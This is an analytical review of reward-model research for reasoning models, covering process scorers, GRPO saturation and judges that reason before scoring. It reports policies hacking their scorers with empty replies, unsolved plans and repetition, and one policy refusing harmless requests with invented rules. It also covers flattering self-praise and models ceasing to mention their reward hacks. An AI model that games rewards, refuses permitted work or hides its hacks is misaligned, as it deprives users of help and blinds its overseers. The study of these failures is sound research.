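In both min-form columns, training makes all nine steps less likely. At $T = 1$ the largest reduction is at step 5, the first wrong step, and Cheng and colleagues present this as an advantage of their rule. But at $T = 0.1$ the sound planning steps are penalised as much as the first error. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward has the same fault. The penalty on good steps is offset only if the same steps also appear in answers that succeed.

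### The training runs

The scorer in these runs had 7 billion parameters. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, was 57.5, slightly above the previous best of 56.5. Cheng and colleagues used it to train three Qwen policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 competition problems. They trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. GRPO is similar but also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

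With sum-form returns, training the mathematics-tuned 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With min-form returns, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

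| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.5 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Process scores only, min-form | 40.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Known answers only | 40.6 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Process scores, plus known answers for a tenth of problems | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

Training on process scores alone, which needs no answer key, thus worked about as well as training on known answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. But the reported average of 49.3 is doubtful, because the five published benchmark scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for known answers. Either the average or one of the scores is probably a misprint.

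The 53.3 also depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, which has 40 problems. The policy trained on the mixed reward solved 33 of them, and the one trained on known answers solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed-reward policy's lead averages 0.6 points. Still, the mixed reward came first for all three policies, so it probably helps.

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how the runs ended. With process scores alone, the policy began to hack the scorer at about step 270. The process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment with only process scores. The min-form rule delayed the failure about tenfold compared with the sum, and the known answers for 800 problems kept it from appearing.

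### Plans, giant steps and thank-you notes

The hacks took three forms, one of which was to write a plan without solving the problem. Asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10° + 1/\sin^2 20° + 1/\sin^2 40°$, a policy wrote seven steps with headings, listed identities one might use, and finished by recommending adding the results, without calculating anything. Sum-form returns cause this hack, and the min-form rule removes it.

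Another hack exploited the way the program counts steps, which is by splitting an answer at blank lines. One version of the training subtracted a baseline, the average reward per step in the other answers, once for every step. If two answers each have a total process reward of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.1, the first step of a two-step answer gets $0.8 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, while the first step of an eight-step answer gets 0. The policy stopped writing blank lines, so each answer became a single step and the scorer could no longer check its parts separately. One such answer gives the length of a triangle's median as $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. Cheng and colleagues removed this incentive by computing the baseline per token, with a fixed maximum length in the denominator.

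The most common hack was the empty reply, and training on process scores alone eventually led to it. The policy got a high score by writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A process reward model of this kind scores each step using only the question and the text so far. The score can't reflect that nothing will follow, so "Thank you." scores well because it contains no mistake.

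Cheng and colleagues call this hack inevitable with the current design of such scorers. That seems too strong for the crudest version, since a program could give zero to any answer without a final result. But the policy could then state a result with no working, and the scorer would have to judge it with little help. Cheng and colleagues suggest generative process reward models as another possible solution but did not test one.

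### A collapse that began with correct answers

Checking results against known answers protects against empty replies, but it can still reward repetitive answers that end in the right result. In a further run with the mixed reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores. Until step 360, the policy's wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than its correct ones, which did no visible harm. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive answers also ended in the right result, and the answer check gave them full marks. Accuracy had collapsed by step 365.

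The process reward model could in principle have given these answers low scores, but its training data contained nothing like them. Cheng and colleagues then tried withholding the reward from correct answers that repeated themselves word for word. This hardly helped, because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their measure of repetition missed.

They conclude that the rewarded repetition caused the collapse. The order of events fits that explanation, but the evidence comes from a single run, and repetition in correct answers could also be an early symptom of a collapse that had already started for another reason. The failed remedy fits either explanation.

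### A weak policy on thirty problems

The runs by Tiwari and colleagues, in which scores rose sharply while accuracy stayed at or near zero, used a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter policy and only the 30 problems from AIME 2024. The peak accuracy of 3–4% with the smaller Skywork scorer is therefore about one problem. With the Qwen scorer, the policy reached a reward of 1.0 in fewer than 100 training steps by writing one empty sentence.

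The policy could solve few of these problems, whatever the reward. Tiwari and colleagues did not report a comparison run with known answers, and such a run might also have raised accuracy very little. Their results show that the score can climb to near its maximum without any improvement in accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of how much the policy would have improved with a better scorer.

To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average scores were:

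| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Policy after training, as written | 0.641 |

Training had raised the score by $0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395$. Rephrasing removed $0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169$ of this gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and call the other 57% the content component.

The remaining 57% of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning, because rephrasing changes the words of a solution but keeps the number of steps, their order, the amount of algebra and the confident final answer. A policy could learn to produce any of these features without reasoning better, and it probably did, since accuracy barely changed. A further test would be to corrupt the logic of the trained policy's solutions while keeping their layout. If the scores stayed high, the remaining gain would be mostly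 due to structure.

The 43% is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. Rephrasing might slightly lower the score of any solution. It lowered scores by 0.02 in the static tests of the larger Skywork scorer, and an effect of that size here would reduce the share due to style to about 38%.

### Why the minimum makes silence safe

At first sight the two papers disagree about the minimum. In PURE it rescued training from an early collapse, whereas Tiwari and colleagues combined the Qwen scorer's step scores in the same way and got an empty sentence almost at once. Both results follow from one property of the rule:

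$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_n,r_{n+1}) \;\le\; \min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it, so a model gains nothing by padding and loses nothing by stopping early. Even with a perfect step scorer, a flawless ten-step proof would score no higher than a harmless opening sentence. Real scorers make mistakes, which favours stopping early even more. If a scorer wrongly marks down one correct step in 20, independently each time, a correct ten-step solution has only about a 60% chance of having no step marked down, whereas a sentence with no mathematics in it contains very little to mark down.

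The strength of the policies probably explains much of the difference in timing, about 270 steps in one case and fewer than 100 in the other. The main PURE policy could already solve 71.8% of the problems in MATH-500 before training, so its honest attempts often scored well and an empty reply could raise its score only a little. But if a policy fails nearly every AIME problem, and its honest attempts average 0.1 while the empty sentence gets 1.0, the sentence scores far higher the first time the policy happens to produce it. The two experiments also differed in their scorers, problems and training algorithms, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

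For the Skywork scorer, Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step as the reward, so adding steps did not in itself raise or lower it. The trained policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions, which is roughly what one would expect when the reward depends on how convincing the solution looks at the end.

### Conditional reward modelling

PURE leaves the step scores alone and changes how training combines them. *Linking Process to Outcome* changes what the scores mean, with a method called conditional reward modelling, or CRM. The scorer predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the solution first goes irretrievably wrong at step $t$, given that it was still sound before. The probability that it is still sound after step $t$ is then

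$$S(t) = (1-h(1))\,(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t))$$

The reward for a step is the change it makes to the logarithm of this probability:

$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log(1-h(t))$$

When training adds up these rewards over a solution with $n$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is $\log S(n)$. Summing is now appropriate because the total estimates whether the whole solution is right.

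Treating Jeff's four step scores as values of $1-h$ gives rewards of −0.05, −0.11, −1.61 and −0.16, a total of −1.93. The correct one-line solution gets −0.22. Padding now lowers the total, by 0.05 for each restatement scored 0.95. The confident fourth step cannot make up for the −1.61 from the third, so this reward also solves the problem of scorers whose later scores don't reflect an early error.

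The scorer learns from solutions labelled with whether the final answer is correct and where the first error occurs. The paper credits CRM's success to the link between steps and outcome, but its results show that the error locations matter at least as much. On MATH500, a 3-billion-parameter scorer trained without error locations was right 47.0% of the time when it chose among 8 answers and 38.2% when it chose among 128. This drop is overoptimisation, and it left the scorer below the 44.8% achieved by a simple majority vote. With all the error locations, the figures were 53.0% and 56.6%. When choosing among 128 answers, the scorer was right 47.6% of the time with a tenth of the locations and 55.0% with half.

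The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy against CRM and several alternatives, and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Without known answers | With known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9 | – |
| PQM (ranks steps against one another) | 36.6 | – |
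| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Known answers only | – | 43.7 |

Training with CRM and no known answers beat training with known answers alone on all six benchmarks. Nearly half of CRM's average lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and training with known answers alone solved 9. Adding known answers to CRM lowered its score there to 10, so differences of a few problems on this benchmark are probably noise. CRM's average lead over PURE, when neither used known answers, is larger at 6.3 points, though PURE did better on AMC23.

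Policies trained with the ordinary process reward model or with PQM scored sharply higher as their accuracy fell, and they padded their answers with repetition, which summed step scores encourage. The policy trained with CRM showed no such decline during the run. As its accuracy rose, it also used more expressions such as "let's check", which the paper takes as a sign of self-reflection. This correlation does not show that the checking was genuine or that it caused the improvement.

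The paper supports its choice of reward with a theorem on potential-based reward shaping, under which adding the change in some measure of progress to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This helps when the original reward is for correct answers. But in the runs without known answers, the scorer's own estimate was the only reward, so the theorem gives no protection against errors in that estimate.

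In theory, a policy trained with CRM could also learn to give empty replies. CRM's rewards are never positive, so the highest possible total is zero, and a harmless sentence with $h$ near zero scores almost that. The training losses would discourage this only if the data included unfinished solutions labelled as wrong. The reported failures include no empty replies, but a policy that already solves most of its problems may take a long time to find them. A longer run with a weaker policy would be a more demanding test.

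### What the laboratories have done

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known decision against learned scorers for reasoning. DeepSeek used neither outcome nor process reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them to counter this would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training. Instead, DeepSeek used a rule to check final answers in mathematics and test cases to check code. Training with this reward and an equally weighted one for format raised the accuracy of the first model, R1-Zero, on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

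*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises further objections from DeepSeek, which had tried process reward models early on. DeepSeek argued that in general reasoning it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Both objections are weaker in school mathematics, where a step is often one line of working, than in an essay or a large program. The paper also quotes DeepSeek's view that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

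Cheng and colleagues' runs support that view more than their headline results suggest. Their PURE runs on process scores alone broke down after about 270 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Both used 512 answers per step, so PURE broke down after roughly 140,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million over R1-Zero's full run. The comparison is crude, since the models, problems and learning rates all differed. But delaying a hack from step 25 to step 270 is of limited use to a developer who wants to train about 40 times longer.

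DeepSeek did use scalar reward models for open-ended requests, where no rule can check the answer. The helpfulness scorer had the same architecture as R1, one of the strongest open models of its day, plus a scalar head, and it learned from 66,000 preference pairs. To reduce shortcuts, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths. It also had the scorer read only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. Even so, DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

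Laboratories have since published little about whether they score individual steps. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that use multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. That description would fit step scores as well as several methods that don't use them.

Training on the written reasoning can also make a model less likely to mention its reward hacks. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that Google analysed to estimate this effect. In that run, hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, while the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

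## When scores stop telling good answers from better ones

A judge that works well at the start of training can become useless later, even if the judge itself doesn't change. Even a rough judge can distinguish a weak policy's good answers from its bad ones, but a strong policy's answers differ only slightly in quality, so they are harder to distinguish. Score saturation therefore matters most late in training, and GRPO makes the problem worse.

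The trouble comes from GRPO's division by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. The average is 0.9025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the last answer's advantage is

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.9025}{0.00433} \approx 1.73$$

If three answers were wrong and one right, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the right one's advantage would be 0.75/0.433, which is also 1.73. A lead of one hundredth of a point therefore trains the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. (With the sample standard deviation, both figures are 1.5.)

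RLOO, the algorithm used in the PURE runs, does not divide by the spread, so its advantages for the last answer would be 0.01 and 1. This avoids the amplification, but a policy whose answers all score about 0.9 learns very little.

The effect on training depends on how noisy the judge is. Suppose repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Spread of true quality in the group | Spread of scores | Share of score variance due to quality |
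|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 14% |

GRPO rescales the scores in all three groups to the same spread, so the updates stay just as large even as the score differences behind them turn into noise. In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge's noise was about as large as the spread of scores. That spread already included the noise, so the real differences between answers may have been close to zero, although the measurement covers only one query.

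Random noise mostly slows training, because it favours different answers each time, but a small, consistent preference is more dangerous. If a reward model adds 0.01 for headings, the bonus hardly matters while answers differ in quality by 0.20. Once the quality differences are smaller than 0.01, headings determine the ranking, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as it reinforced the larger quality differences.

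### Ranking answers in a tournament

ArenaRL compares attempts instead of scoring each one separately. A large language model, Qwen3-Max, reads two attempts together, including their reasoning and tool calls, and scores both. It then scores them again in the reverse order, because such judges tend to favour one position.

ArenaRL ranks a group of 16 answers with 30 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The policy generates one answer without random sampling, and the judge compares the other 15 with it to produce a provisional ranking. A knockout tournament of 15 matches follows, with the strongest answers drawn against the weakest so that good ones do not eliminate each other early. The final positions become rewards, evenly spaced from 1 down to 0.

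The policy trained using the knockout with groups of eight beat reference answers from closed models 32.5% of the time on travel planning. The win rate was 32.9% when every pair was compared, and 30.2% with a double-elimination tournament without the provisional ranking. Increasing the group size to 16 raised the knockout's win rate to 41.8%. The table compares the full method with ordinary GRPO for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The travel and research columns show win rates in per cent, and the writing column shows average judge scores out of 100.

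| Training | Travel planning | Research reports | Research tasks with a valid report | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, separate scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.3 |

GRPO gained nothing on travel planning, as one would expect if noise dominated the scores. However, its judge was given only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the steps the policy took to reach them. The comparison combines two changes, and this extra information could account for a good part of the gain. The win rates for research reports also cover only valid reports, and GRPO produced just 17 of those. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation, although human raters agreed with the automatic verdicts 73.9% of the time.

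Ranking does not remove the amplification. In a group of 16, the top-ranked answer always gets an advantage of +1.63 and the bottom-ranked answer gets −1.63, even if all 16 are equally good. Ranking can therefore only help if comparisons are more accurate than separate scores. This is plausible for travel plans, but ArenaRL did not test it on mathematical proofs.

### Weighting a score by what the reasoning achieves

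*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A judge that gives every answer 0.95 therefore has no effect on their ranking.

Their method, TraceLift, trains a policy to write only the reasoning. A separate model with fixed weights, the executor, reads this reasoning and writes the final answer or program, which a program then checks. The reward is

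$$R = 0.5\,E + 0.5\,m\,u$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the executor's result passes and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a reward model's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. The uplift $u$ is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts.

Suppose the executor succeeds a third of the time without help. The average rewards for four pieces of reasoning would then be:

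| Success rate with the reasoning | Score $m$ | Reward | Reward if every score were 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The score separates the two helpful pieces of reasoning only if it differs between them. When reasoning makes the executor worse, a high score cannot offset the harm, because it increases the penalty.

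Han and colleagues also tried a prompted 7-billion-parameter language model in place of their trained reward model. It gave 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning a perfect 1.0. If the scores were independent, every piece of reasoning would get the same score in about 69% of groups of eight. The policy trained with this model solved 51.6% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% for training on execution success alone and 54.9% for the full method.

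The trained reward model learned from sets of solutions to the same problem, with sound reasoning in one and small inserted errors in the others. This is close to the comparison that GRPO requires. On unseen mathematics problems with the same kinds of inserted error, the model ranked the sound version first in 96% of sets. It was still of little use without the uplift, since adding its score to execution success without multiplying by $u$ also gave 51.6% on coding.

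Across three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, TraceLift beat training on execution success by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics. The largest mathematics gain shrank to 1.8 points when Han and colleagues updated all of the policy's parameters instead of a small add-on.

The uplift is a noisy measurement. With three attempts each way, its standard deviation can reach 0.41, while the average uplift late in training was about 0.08, so luck must often determine which reasoning in a group gets the credit. These errors are random, though, and should average out over many updates, unlike a reward model's bias towards a style.

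### Judges whose standards move

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter image model for virtual try-on, which shows a person wearing a chosen garment. In one version, GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist for each pair of photographs and marked every item as passed or failed. The share of items it marked as failed changed during training. It was 11% in the first five steps and 14% in the next fourteen, fell to 3% around step 40, then rose to 15% at step 60 and 19% by the end.

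Ikezogwo and colleagues infer that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. Their measurements suggest that the images changed too. For garments photographed flat, a separate error count fell from 6.02 before training to 5.06 at step 40, then rose to 5.60 at step 60. The images at step 60 still had fewer errors than at the start but failed more checklist items, so the judge's scoring may also have drifted. Having the judge re-score a fixed set of old images at intervals would separate the two effects.

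These percentages can't be applied to mathematical reasoning, but checklists for text can saturate in the same way. In one image example, 19 of the 37 checklist items were generic checks for faults such as blur or duplicated limbs. Every image passed them, so about half the list could not distinguish the candidates. Drift is mainly a problem for prompted judges, especially hosted ones that a provider may update. A scalar reward model with fixed weights gives the same answer the same score each time.

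*CogEvol* (2026) describes how its developers fixed an overly generous judge. They trained models with 4 and 27 billion parameters to produce slides and interactive web pages for teaching. On 500 pages from the larger model's starting checkpoint, the judge gave an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, with full marks for 91% of pages. The developers then rewrote the judge's prompts to include a concrete description of a page that deserves each score. The average fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got full marks.

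By Han and colleagues' rule, lowering every score by the same amount would have achieved nothing. The evidence for a real improvement is that the judge's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.74 on 128 pages. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the developers also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate prompts. The pages also came from a weak model and a strong one, and telling their pages apart is easier than ranking eight pages that one model wrote for the same request, as GRPO requires.

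The training questions can cause saturation too. When CogEvol restricted slide training to requests from a single generator, the eight slides in each group received similar scores, and performance fell below its starting level within 200 steps. Returning to requests from several generators fixed the problem. CogEvol also adds random noise of up to 0.03 to the advantages, so that tied groups still produce an update. This update contains no information about quality, but it is small. If the noise were added to the scores before normalisation instead, normalisation would scale it up to the size of ordinary advantages.

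### Different scores for equally good answers

The opposite fault is oversensitivity, in which a judge gives clearly different scores to equally good answers. The spread makes the scores look informative, but it does not reflect quality.

Ikezogwo and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked the judge to list every error in an image and based the reward on the list. For eight images of the same dress, the lists contained between 0 and 17 errors. The image with no listed errors was missing the dress's long sleeves, and a better image that included them got a lower reward because the judge had listed two minor faults. Training on these rewards left the error count for flat-photographed garments almost unchanged, at 6.03. When the judge instead counted errors without listing them and gave only a score for each of five aspects, training reduced the count to 5.31. Much of the noise therefore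 seems to have come from writing out the list.

Another fix is to group scores into bins and treat all answers in a bin as equal. With bins 0.1 wide and an edge at 0.90, the scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 become a tie, and GRPO makes no update. But scores of 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.90 straddle the edge, and the last answer's advantage is 1.73 again. If the edges fall at random, a gap of 0.01 crosses one 10% of the time, so binning would remove 90% of these spurious gaps, and the rest would still produce the same advantage as before.

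Bins 0.1 wide would also remove half of all real gaps of 0.05. The right width depends on the judge's noise, which a developer can estimate by scoring the same answers several times. Wide bins are a poor choice for a saturated judge. If all its scores lie between 0.8 and 0.9, bins 0.1 wide could erase the ranking.

Training on rankings can build a similar fault into the reward model itself, as *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* described in 2023. Suppose a reward model learns from rankings of three answers, with scores limited to between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss over the three pairs is lowest when the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, will approach those scores for every question, whether the middle answer is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. The paper's remedy was to make the loss depend on the question,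 so that scores could sit near the two extremes for questions with one right answer and spread more evenly for open-ended ones. ArenaRL's evenly spaced rewards also discard the size of the differences between answers, but by design.

### Scorers trained without labels

A process reward model can also learn to give every solution the same verdict during its own training. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran into this while training a scorer without step labels or known answers. They start from a 14-billion-parameter language model and insert a plus sign after each step of a solution until a supposed first error, which gets a minus sign. The probabilities that the model assigns to these signs show how plausible it finds an error at step $j$:

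$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

The scorer, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, then learns to pick positions with a high $S$.

Language models judge more reliably when given several cases together, so Gadetsky and colleagues join several marked solutions into one text. But if every solution has its first error marked at step 3, the model follows the pattern and assigns a high probability to the same marking in the next solution, wherever the real error is. A scorer could therefore do well in training by giving every solution the same label. Gadetsky and colleagues correct the joint score for this effect. They also reward the scorer for keeping some uncertainty, and set the strength of that reward by watching the training curves for signs of collapse.

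The resulting scorer averaged 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the original language model judging one solution at a time. Its average was well below the 57.5 of the supervised 7-billion-parameter scorer behind PURE. Best-of-8 selection hardly separated the ten scorers in the comparison, which all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. The new scorer reached 60.1%, level with a supervised scorer trained on the same solutions.

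Reinforcement learning produced a larger difference. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's min-form rule to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy. Training collapsed in fewer than 50 steps with the supervised scorer but finished without visible reward hacking with the unsupervised one. The policy trained with the unsupervised scorer averaged 54.3% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training on known answers. This is evidence that policies trained only on process scores don't always end up hacking them, at least in runs of this length. But a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy hacked both scorers, and it is unclear why the unsupervised one resisted hacking for longer with the mathematics policies.

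## Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring

A generative judge can write out its reasoning before scoring, whereas a scalar reward model has to do all its checking in one pass through the network. For Jeff's walk, the judge could write that the round trip is 6 miles, multiply by five to get 30, compare that with the four-step solution's answer of 15, and then give a score. It can also set out criteria and apply them one by one. Because the judge samples its text, a developer can collect several different judgments of the same answer and combine them.

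These are good reasons to expect better scores on a fixed set of answers. The evidence is much less reassuring about whether those scores stay reliable when a policy is trained against them.

### How a judgment becomes a reward

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes the principles it will judge by, and then writes a critique that gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. A program then extracts only the scores.

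Training starts with judgments sampled from existing language models. The developers keep the judgments that rank the best answer first, drop the questions on which every judgment was right, and fine-tune on what remains. They then apply GRPO to the judge itself, with the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the best answer gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When there is only one answer, its score has to match the label. The reward does not depend on the critique, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason still gets the full reward. In the first stage, the developers sometimes told the model which answer was best and asked for a judgment that agreed. In some of the resulting critiques, the model took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

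To improve the finished judge's results, Liu, Wang and colleagues sample up to 32 judgments and add up the scores. With 32 judgments, the totals run from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. They also train a scalar reward model to predict which judgments are sound, and count only the half it rates highest. The strongest version of the system uses this filter, so it still depends on a scalar reward model.

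The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar reward model that its developers built on the same base model. PPE Correctness covers tasks with checkable answers, and the overall score averages it with three other benchmarks.

| Scorer (27 billion parameters) | Overall | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry loss | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 |
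| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, filtered | 72.8 | 63.2 |

The generative judge scores higher overall but lower on correctness, which matters most for reasoning. Its lead comes from other material, especially the RMB benchmark, where a single judgment scored 69.0 against 57.9. DeepSeek-R1, which writes at great length before answering, still did worse on a sample of 300 test cases than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had completed only the first training stage. All these tests used fixed answers, and Liu, Wang and colleagues left reinforcement learning against the judge for future work.

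RLLM, a later system from Meta, does train policies this way (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning over mathematical objects*). The judge is trained on answers from the policy it will later grade. A stronger model labels those answers, and the judge gets a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. It can grade answers singly, in pairs or in longer lists, with or without a reference answer.

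A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning did better on five mathematics benchmarks than the same policy trained with a scalar reward model or a rule-based checker. It also did better on open-ended instructions. This is some of the best evidence for written reasoning in mathematical training, but the scalar model had only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of written reasoning from that of a fourfold difference in size. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the method works only when the judge is considerably stronger than the policy.

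### Two kinds of judge under the same gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) separated the two factors more carefully. It used the gold-judge method, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for the true reward. The tasks were general instructions such as writing requests, so the results are about open-ended work, not mathematics.

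The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. One kind of judge, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The other kind, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. It then went through GRPO with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

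where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat s$ the judge's. Being two points off still earns 0.95. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly: malformed judgments fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

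With the score-only judges, the policies' scores from the training judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their gold scores peaked and then dropped. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the drop, but none of the four sizes prevented it, and neither did a KL penalty. With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

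Static agreement scores barely predicted this difference. The table gives these scores on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with checklists from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
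| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point but had opposite results. The table also shows that writing something before the score isn't enough to prevent hacking, since judges that developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning alone were hacked much like the score-only ones.

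The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request by citing a rule it had made up, and added text that presented the refusal as the correct response. The gold judge's instructions already contained safeguards against answers written to manipulate it, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

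The rising gold curve was therefore also a sign of overoptimisation. The policy had found a weakness that the training judge and the gold judge shared, and the experiment had no other measure that could have shown a decline. The score-only judges' failures were more useful in one respect, because the gold judge could detect them.

The most likely reason is that the successful judges had learned the gold judge's way of reasoning, including its weaknesses, so a policy that fools one of them has a good chance of fooling the gold judge too. This explanation also fits the judges that were not trained on this reasoning, because the hacks they encouraged did not fool the gold judge. But the weakness can't be limited to the gold judge and the judges trained on its reasoning. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the same 8-billion-parameter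 policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share some faults. On the benchmark's harder prompts the policy scored only 39.1%, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the same level.

The problem was worse when the judge compared answers in pairs. An 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs when it reasoned and 90.0% when it did not. The policy trained with the reasoning version scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. It reached these scores by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met, and by repeatedly praising the answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as part of the request.

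None of this applies directly to a mathematics problem with a known answer, where a refusal would be wrong. It is more relevant to proofs and explanations, where the judge's reading is the only basis for the score.

### Checklists as rewards

Developers can narrow a judge's task by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied how a policy trained on such a reward behaves on medical and scientific questions.

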